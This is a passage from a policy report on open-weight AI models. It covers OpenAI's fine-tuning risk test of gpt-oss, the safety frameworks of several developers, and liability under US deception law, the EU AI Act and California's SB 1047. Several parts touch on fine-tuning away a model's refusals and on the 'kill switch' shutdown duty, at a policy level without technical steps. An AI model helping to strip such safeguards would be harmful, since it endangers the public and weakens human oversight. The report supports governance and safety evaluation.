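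OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model without fine-tuning scored close to the fine-tuned model. OpenAI released the weights.

### What the gpt-oss test could not settle

The comparison with other open models changed during the study. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main comparison, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Moonshot and Alibaba released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss in August therefore added less risk than releasing it a few weeks earlier would have, although the model itself was no safer. The answer to OpenAI's other question, about the High threshold, does not depend on what competitors have released.

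Some weaknesses of the method exaggerate how dangerous gpt-oss was compared with other open models. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the competing models, so the comparison understates what attackers could already do with them.

Other weaknesses could mean the model is more dangerous than the tests showed. The training sets were small, and the cyber set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model worked with simple tools, while an attacker might build better ones or combine several models. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological text out of the original training data, and the researchers did not test what would happen if an attacker put it back. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack.

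OpenAI let METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang review the method before release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. These changes led to better tests and clearer reporting, but OpenAI chose the reviewers and made the final decision.

A developer could not rely on the result for a model released today. Kimi K3 has since completed a full attack on AISI's simulated company network, while gpt-oss failed on much simpler networks. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need new safeguards. They also advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because small increases can accumulate.

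### Meta's framework and its releases

Meta had a safety framework when it released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025, but Özcan and colleagues note that the company published no assessment of the model against that framework. At the time, the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

That July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. In April 2026, Meta released the first Muse Spark as a closed model and announced a stricter framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

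Under version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta rates each frontier model before applying safeguards. It considers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI.

| Rating | What the model could do | Meta's rule | What this means for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Could not substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Meta may deploy it | Meta may publish the weights |
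| High | Could substantially contribute once deployed | Deploy only with tested safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate | The safeguards have to withstand people who retrain the model |
| Critical | Could substantially contribute even during development, or could uniquely enable a catastrophe that safeguards cannot prevent in the planned form of release | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable; deploy only if safeguards reduce it to moderate | Publication is almost impossible |

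Meta's method for testing open-weight models resembles OpenAI's. When Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it promises to train the model in the dangerous subject and estimate the most the model could do. For a closed model without a fine-tuning service, Meta considers only attackers who send requests to the model.

In its first cyber test, Meta gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple challenges. If the success rate in any category reaches 75%, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" and holds back the release until it has finished harder tests. The test is sensitive because a model that solves each challenge in only 13% of independent attempts would, on average, solve about 75% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75).

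Meta also uses a different baseline from OpenAI, which compared gpt-oss with other open models. In its cyber scenarios, Meta asks whether an attack becomes much cheaper or faster than it would be without any frontier AI. Because this baseline doesn't change as other models are released, Meta might have to withhold a model even if criminals could download an equally dangerous one from another developer.

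Meta has since followed a mixed release policy. In August 2026 it released an open model for developers alongside a manifesto by Zuckerberg (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that the only safe path is to concentrate control of AI. But in September Meta had still not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, its strongest model at the time (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026), though it planned to publish those of version 1.2.

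In October, Meta kept its new and more capable model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance. Three days after announcing Muse Wonder, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the open model is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score on a general index by only one point.

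Keeping the best model closed and publishing an older one fits a cautious safety policy. It also suits a company that wants to sell access to its best model, and the public evidence does not show which reason mattered more.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model met the release thresholds in the company's safety framework. On release day, Meta published results in a model card and promised the full evaluation report "soon". The framework requires a report "in a timely manner", which allows some delay. If outsiders find a mistake in a late report on a closed model, the developer can still restrict access. Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, so by the time outsiders can check the full report, people may already be running copies that no cloud company monitors.

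### Nvidia, Mistral and Chinese developers

Nvidia, which publishes the open-weight Nemotron models, issued its own framework in 2025. Under the framework, Nvidia would at first restrict access to the weights of a model with frontier abilities, and it would limit unsafe fine-tuning in its own customisation service. The access restriction ends when Nvidia publishes the weights, and the fine-tuning limits do not affect people who fine-tune the model elsewhere.

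Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and built its business on open weights. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that it offered only a framework for moderating user input, without further testing for dangerous abilities. Mistral can apply this moderation on its own service, but someone who downloads a Mistral model can leave it out. Mistral had also reportedly agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for more than input moderation.

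Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to test models before release, protect data and be more open about their safety work. These commitments do not include the central Seoul promise to set danger thresholds and withhold a model that crosses them.

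China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that defects in an open-source model can spread to products that other developers build on it. But the framework is guidance for the whole industry, and following it does not commit a company to any particular release decision.

Chinese developers have published some safety results. DeepSeek included a safety evaluation of R1 in its *Nature* article of September 2025, and Moonshot reported tests of Kimi K2's resistance to harmful requests. These results can help a business choose a model, but they mostly cover the model as released. Wallace and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier Western reports. The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 before its release, which gave outsiders a chance to find dangers in time, but such tests help only if the developer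 is willing to act on the results.

### Different decisions about similar models

Özcan and colleagues found that some developers had thorough procedures while others had no structured framework. Outsiders could not verify whether a company followed its framework. A company could therefore decide that a model was too dangerous to publish, and a competitor could then publish a similar one after little testing.

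In their main example, from 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined set of general benchmarks.

This shows how differently the two companies treated models of similar general ability, but it is weak evidence that R1 was as dangerous. A model can be good at mathematics or programming without being equally useful to someone making a weapon, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks do not match Anthropic's risk measures. There is some direct evidence in OpenAI's study, where the same version of R1 scored a few points below the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below its own threshold, but nobody in that study fine-tuned R1 to find its upper limit.

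### Small projects and volunteers

A voluntary commitment covers only those who make it. Developer B, the startup, has no duties under the Seoul commitments unless it signs them. Even if A signed, neither Developer C, the volunteer who fine-tunes A's model, nor someone who fixes a bug in a library that runs the model would have duties under them. Hugging Face, where C uploads the fine-tuned model, was not among the original signatories.

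If A promised to consider foreseeable misuse, it should still have tested what people like C could do to its model. But A did not promise to check every version that others make, and could not keep such a promise. Under Meta's framework, a model with small changes inherits the original's risk rating and needs at least equivalent safeguards. That rule commits Meta when it modifies its own models, but not a volunteer who modifies one of them.

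A could put duties on C through its licence, which is separate from A's safety framework. C could also choose to follow good practice by listing its changes and rerunning the original refusal tests on the new version. C does not need a safety department to do this, and the tests would catch some of the accidental damage that fine-tuning can do to safeguards.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

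A company that makes a voluntary safety promise can break the law by misleading people about it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC counts businesses among the consumers it protects. Most states have similar laws.

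The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and the settlement put it under a binding order. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. Often, the first deception case turns a voluntary promise into a legal order, and breaking that order brings the large penalty.

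Suppose a developer writes in its safety framework, "We fine-tune every open-weight model to estimate its worst-case abilities before release." The developer skips this test for one model but announces that the model met the framework, and a hospital chooses the model partly for that reason. The FTC would have a plausible case because the developer made a specific false statement that mattered to a customer.

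The case would be much weaker if A had run the test honestly and reached the wrong conclusion, because a mistaken judgement is not in itself deceptive. It would also be weaker if A had only promised to "take safety seriously", which courts tend to treat as too vague to rely on. A can change its framework, as long as it does not let customers believe the old one still applies. The Seoul signatories expressly kept the right to revise their approaches, but promised to explain changes publicly.

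Deception law would be less help to someone harmed by a criminal who used the model. That person may never have seen A's framework, and the harm came from the misuse. Investors would have a more direct legal route if A is a listed company, because securities law prohibits false statements that matter to people buying its shares.

C made no promise, so it cannot have broken one. But if C sold the fine-tuned model and falsely advertised that the model had passed A's safety tests, C would be making a deceptive claim too.

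A statute can remove the need to show that anyone was misled. California, for example, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. What a developer must do then depends heavily on how its framework is worded. Meta writes that it "will" carry out extra training tests before publishing weights, but that it "may" explore how a model could cause harm in combination with others. A regulator could check whether Meta kept the first commitment, but the second statement leaves the choice to Meta. Enforcement therefore gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also a reason to make fewer firm ones.

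## The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes parts of the voluntary safety frameworks compulsory. It covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. For models released before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

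The Act imposes fewer duties on open-source developers, unless their model is among the most powerful. Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

### Separate exemptions for systems and models

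The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot with its interface. If Developer B, the startup, publishes its weights with a free chat program, the weights are a model and the program is a system, so B has to check a different exemption for each.

Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited under Article 5, or covered by the transparency rules in Article 50. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, and to put a machine-readable mark on generated text, images, audio and video. Most products built on a language model talk to people or generate text, so the exemption is narrower than it first seems.

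Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt open-source general-purpose models from only some duties. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets these criteria but does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, does not count as general-purpose.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any general-purpose model with systemic risk |
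|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | Yes |

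The exemption exists because an open release already provides much of the transparency that the documentation duties are meant to create. But weights don't show what a developer trained on, or whether it used work from publishers who had opted out, so the copyright policy and training summary are still required.

The Act's open-source exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, because publishing a model's weights does not make it less dangerous. According to Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the AI Office should hear about such models early because measures to comply with the Act may be harder to carry out after a developer releases the weights.

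### The licence test

To qualify for the model exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without charge. It must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. It does not have to publish training data or code. A model with a permissive licence can therefore qualify for the exemption without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

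The European Commission lists restrictions that disqualify a licence:

- limits to research or non-commercial use;
- bans on passing on the model or its components;
- extra licensing once the number of users passes a threshold;
- separate commercial licences for particular uses.

A licence can require people to credit the original developer or share modified versions on the same terms. It can also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly single out a group of users. Developers can verify who downloads a model but cannot discriminate by country of origin.

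A developer also loses the open-source exemption by charging for the model indirectly. This happens if people can reach the model only through the developer's own paid or ad-supported website, or if the model won't work without paid support. Collecting personal data in exchange for access also counts as a charge, unless the developer uses the data only for security. The developer may still sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free model.

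The guidelines don't assess any actual licence, but their examples make most of the well-known ones fairly easy to judge.

| Licence | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek, GLM-5.2) | Passes | Users only have to keep the copyright notice |
| Apache 2.0 (Qwen, gpt-oss, Muse Glimmer) | Passes | The main conditions concern notices and attribution |
| Llama 3.1 | Fails | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need another licence |
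| Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open | Fail | Companies that sell access need a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue |
| GLM-5.3 | Uncertain | Zhipu could defend its security review as a safety measure, but the review applies only to very large companies |
| Gemma, first three generations | Probably fails | Google reserved a right to restrict use |

A developer whose licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption can still release the model in the EU, but it must meet the same documentation duties as a closed developer.

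### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed this threshold or will cross it. Because companies plan their computing in advance, they may learn this before training starts.

The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, even discarded samples. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose answers the developer uses to teach a smaller one, a method called distillation. A developer could therefore distil a model that took 10^26 operations into a small one and stay below the threshold, although the small model may have learned much of what the large one can do. The Commission can close this gap case by case by designating models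 below the threshold that have equivalent capabilities or impact.

For example, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. If each chip performed 4×10^14 useful operations per second, a typical rate, training used (2.1×10^6) × 3,600 × (4×10^14), or about 3×10^24 operations. Unless private synthetic data added a great deal of compute, gpt-oss is below the threshold and can use the exemption.

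Developer A's model took 2×10^26 operations to train, twenty times the threshold, and Developer B's took 3×10^25, three times the threshold. Both developers must notify the Commission, and neither can use the open-source exemption, however permissive the licence.

B can argue that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects this standard to rise as the frontier advances, so B has a reasonable case in late 2026 if benchmarks show its model far behind. B must supply the evidence and meet all the duties in the meantime, and it cannot rely on its safeguards to argue that the model is safe. If the Commission accepts B's argument, the permissive licence again exempts B from all duties except the copyright policy, the training summary and general cooperation with the authorities.

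### The one-third rule for modified models

Someone who modifies another developer's model can become a "provider", the Act's term for the party that carries these duties. The Commission considers them a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a working rule, it applies this to modifications that use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

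Training A's model took 2×10^26 operations, so anyone who modifies it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than about 6.7×10^25 operations, a third of that amount. If the model has a trillion weights, reaching this threshold means training it on another 11 trillion tokens. For B's model, the threshold is 10^25 operations. Developer C, the volunteer, used 10^21 operations to modify A's model, about 1/67,000 of the threshold, so C does not become a provider.

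C may not know how much computation A used. If C cannot estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24, because A's model poses systemic risk. C is still far below that. But this threshold is one-twentieth of the one based on A's real figure, so a company that used much more computation than C to train its version could become a provider only because A kept the figure private.

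A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* adds that the modifier must comply at once, even if the original model is old enough that its provider has until August 2027 to comply.

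The one-third threshold measures the size of a change to a model better than its danger. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it, far below the threshold, but may be more dangerous than months of extra training on French literature. Since the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could in principle argue that someone who removed refusals had significantly changed the systemic risk. It has given no sign of how large a change in risk would count, and a low bar could make thousands of hobbyists responsible for frontier safety assessments.

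The Commission's explanation puts that responsibility on the original developer instead. The Commission holds modifiers responsible above the threshold because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect the risk. This implies that A should foresee smaller changes, including C's, and take them into account before releasing the weights.

Under the guidelines, the provider of a model hosted on Hugging Face is the developer who uploads it, not Hugging Face. If a group of volunteers builds a general-purpose model together, the provider is usually the group's coordinator. Someone who only fixes a bug in a library that runs models is not a provider, because they have not developed a model, although separate EU laws cover software security and product liability.

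### Meeting the systemic-risk duties after release

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these requirements. Providers that follow it write a safety framework and a report on each model, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation.

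| Duty | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Test it as released, and after fine-tuning it as an attacker would | Test it again as people find new methods of attack |
| Reduce systemic risks | Filter the training data, train refusals, release in stages or withhold the weights | Publish safer versions and warnings, without being able to replace existing copies |
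| Report serious incidents | Set up a way for users and researchers to report them | Report known incidents, and search public sources for others |
| Protect the model | Prevent theft of the weights | No need to keep the published weights secret |

Security is the easiest of these duties for an open-weight developer. Under the code, a developer must protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. It can also skip the code's security measures for a model less capable than one people can already download. The duty therefore applies mainly during training and testing, when someone could steal the weights before the developer has decided whether they are safe to publish.

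Developers can also evaluate open-weight models under the code. It expects testers to try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as realistic attackers would, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are a good example. The code also expects safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. Few safeguards on open weights would, so the developer may have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

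Incident reporting depends on what A can find out. The code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, starting when the company learns that its model was involved. A cannot see what people do with private copies, but the code suggests other sources of information, including software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media. A can also ask cloud companies that run the model to report serious misuse.

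Reducing risk throughout a model's life is the hardest duty for the developer of an open-weight model to meet. If researchers find a dangerous use a year after release, the developer can no longer correct or recall every copy. The European Commission asks for measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate", so the developer could argue that it need not do the impossible. A regulator could also conclude that the developer should have foreseen the problem and kept the weights private. The Act does not ban open releases of systemic-risk models, but compliance depends mostly on whether the developer can justify the decision to release.

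### Which open-weight developers signed the code

The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, all of which publish the weights of at least some models. Smaller signatories with open-weight models included Aleph Alpha, Pleias and ServiceNow. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign the code. Meta argued that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu were not on the August 2025 list of signatories either, so most of the companies behind today's strongest open-weight models had not signed.

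Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it meets its duties, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

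### Powers and fines since August 2026

The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require safety measures, order a recall, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For A, with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum is about $60 million. For B, the maximum is €15 million, most of its annual revenue, because 3% would be only $600,000 and the Act's lower limits for small companies do not apply to these fines. Fines must be proportionate, so B is unlikely to face the maximum for a paperwork error.

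Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and as much access as the developer's own staff have when it evaluates the model. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. If the model is open-weight, officials can download the weights themselves, but they still need the developer's help to examine unpublished training code or test records.

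In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. Such an order is far more useful before a developer uploads open weights than after, and the early notification duty gives the AI Office a chance to act in time.

A company has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings against it. The Commission normally has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. Investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

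### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change the two open-source exemptions, the systemic-risk duties or the fines for model providers.

One amendment removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. That power was one way the Commission could have extended the code to companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta.

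Other amendments affect open-source systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that most duties for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amendments also restate a rule that suppliers to high-risk systems must sign a written agreement with the company that uses their work. People who publish open-source tools and components are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not.

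Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Article 2(12) does not exempt open-source systems. A developer breaks the ban by releasing a system intended to produce such material. Releasing a system without adequate safeguards also breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification".

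Offenders already make abuse images with downloadable models, so the meaning of "significant technical modification" will matter. Retraining an image model for weeks would probably qualify. It is less clear whether adding a small file of extra weights, which a user can download and install in minutes, would qualify. The EU did recognise that developers have less control after an open release, and according to a recital, what a developer must do about reported misuse depends on how it distributed the system.

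### Uncertainty for researchers and volunteers

The Act applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", including free ones, but it does not define that phrase. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that this ambiguity puts academics at risk. The Act exempts models made and used solely for scientific research, but uploading one to Hugging Face may count as placing it on the market, which would end the exemption. Major machine-learning conferences encourage such uploads so that others can check the results.

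Wernick and Meding overstate the problem for general-purpose models when they warn that researchers could face the same requirements as Meta, Google or Anthropic. The Commission raised its computing threshold for such models after a public consultation, partly because non-commercial groups had trained many of the smaller ones purely for research. An academic group whose model is above 10^23 operations but poses no systemic risk can use an open-source licence and need little more than a copyright policy and a training summary. The summary should be easy for a group like Ai2, which already publishes its data. The warning is stronger for researchers who publish a working high-risk system, because Article 2(12) does not exempt such systems.

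The uncertainty about commercial activity also affects volunteers. The one-third rule protects C, but a hobby collective that trains a model from scratch cannot rely on it. The guidelines give uploading to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, but they do not explain when a free upload by volunteers is commercial.

### False claims of openness

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) expect some companies to claim the Act's open-source exemption while keeping key details secret. Such openwashing is an example of what they call "avoision", conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, although the documentation that open-source developers avoid is only part of what the Act can require.

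A month after Yew and colleagues presented their paper, the Commission's guidelines ruled out the most obvious abuses of the exemption, such as research-only licences and models that people can use only on a paid website. But a company can still qualify while withholding its training code, most details of its data and its test results. The test results would normally go into technical documentation, which exempt developers don't have to produce, and nobody can work them out from the weights. The Commission can demand information from an exempt developer, but only if it knows what to ask for.

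The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which limits the damage from such claims. A company can avoid some paperwork on a mid-sized model by calling it open-source, but it cannot avoid a frontier safety assessment that way.

### Biological models outside the definition

Some dangerous models may fall outside the Act because they are not general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) examines ESM3, a model that designs proteins. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it predicts the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion weights, is free to download for research, but the developer offers the larger versions only through a service with safety filters.

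Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the weapon, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that their judgements are subjective and experimentally untested, and that getting materials and laboratory access remains difficult. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

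Their legal argument is stronger. The Act mentions biological weapons when it explains systemic risk, and it lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs to consider when designating a model. But a model can only pose "systemic risk" in the legal sense if it is general-purpose, and the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model is that it can generate language, images or video, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also exclude models made specifically to simulate physical systems, which is closer to what ESM3 does.

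The paper reports that training the smallest version took 1.07×10^24 operations, well above the Commission's 10^23 threshold, but that figure looks wrong. The paper gives 771 billion training tokens, and by the usual estimate, one pass through that data with 1.4 billion weights would take 6 × (1.4×10^9) × (7.71×10^11), or about 6.5×10^21 operations. The 1.07×10^24 figure fits the version with 98 billion weights much better. The open version therefore probably fails the computing test as well as the language test.

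Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which could be combined:

- The Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model.
- It could change its guidelines to include models that do many different tasks within one field.
- Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model can pose systemic risk without being general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as export controls on dual-use technology or its planned biotechnology law.

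They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, but it would require a very broad reading of the word "general" and invite a court challenge. The Commission could also change the guidelines quickly because it can act alone, but dropping only the language requirement would probably still exclude the open version because of its size. Amending the Act would be slower but would deal with the problem more directly. The July 2026 amendments did not do so.

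## California's vetoed bill, SB 1047

A year before the EU's duties began, California nearly made frontier developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophic uses of their models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the Legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The dispute over the bill has shaped American debate about open weights since. Wiener amended the bill several times, so many of the best-known objections concern wording that later changed.

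### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the dollar threshold, which would have risen only with inflation.

In July 2024, 10^26 training operations cost roughly $100 million, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. At that price, Developer A's model, trained with 2×10^26 operations, cost about $200 million, so the bill would have covered it. Developer B's model, trained with 3×10^25 operations, was too small to be covered, as was every open-weight model of the time. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8×10^25 operations.

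The dollar test would have exempted increasingly powerful models as computing became cheaper. If prices fell by a little more than half, A could train the same model for under $100 million and have no duties under the bill.

Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developer C's 10^21 operations would have cost about $1,000, so C would have had no duties.

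### What a developer had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. The protocol would have needed to explain how the developer's tests dealt with later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent that. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have banned release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm. The developer would also have had to hire an outside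 auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill would have let California's Attorney General sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or 30% for a repeat violation. A would have faced up to about $20 million for a first violation and about $60 million for a repeat, plus any damages. The Attorney General could also have sought a court order, which could have stopped a release before anyone downloaded the weights.

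### A's responsibility for C's version

Suppose C fine-tunes A's model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and a criminal uses C's version to attack a power grid. C would have had no duties under the bill, although a victim could still have sued C under ordinary law. A's duties would have covered derivatives as well as the original model. A could not have used its licence to pass its liability on to C, because the bill would have made such terms void.

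The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which supported the bill, doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of every version fine-tuned with fewer than 3×10^25 operations. It noted that GPT-4's training reportedly used 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI said a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth as much text. The committee wanted to let regulators adjust the thresholds as evidence came in. But lowering the fine-tuning threshold far enough to relieve A would have made volunteers like C responsible for frontier safety tests.

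In August, Wiener amended the bill to protect the volunteers. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups, explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments set a permanent $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which no agency could lower. People also had to count only the computation they used themselves, which matters for open models because many people may modify a model before someone downloads it.

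The same amendments also gave A narrower relief by making it responsible only if its model had caused or materially enabled the harm. A was not liable if the criminal could have caused the same harm just as easily without its model. But if C had only unlocked an ability that A's training created, A was probably liable.

As amended, the bill's definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude C's version. This looks like a drafting mistake, since Calvin presents the minimum as protection for people who fine-tune models. Even if a court had applied the definition as written, A would still have had to test for modifications like C's and consider whether its original model could materially enable a catastrophe.

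### The shutdown requirement

Critics called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch". An early version covered copies on computers controlled by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. It made an exception for some licences, which the California Chamber of Commerce found hard to interpret. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* read the requirement as covering every derivative, and asked how a developer could shut down a model that other people had downloaded. The Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted the bill to limit developers' duties to what they control.

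In June, the Assembly committee limited the shutdown duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, pointed out on 2 August that the limit did not apply to the covered model. This omission may not have mattered, because the bill already defined derivatives to include unmodified copies, but the wording was unclear. The final bill applied the limit to both covered models and derivatives.

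Critics kept raising the objection after the wording that had caused it was changed. On 6 August, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024) that programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone might delete. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made a similar argument the next day. Wiener (2024) replied that developers had no duty to shut down models they had already open-sourced, and the final text supports that.

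The bill extended one shutdown power beyond the developer by requiring operators of very large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing to train a covered model. A startup running a downloaded model on a few rented chips would have used far less.

### Testing the predictions of a chilling effect

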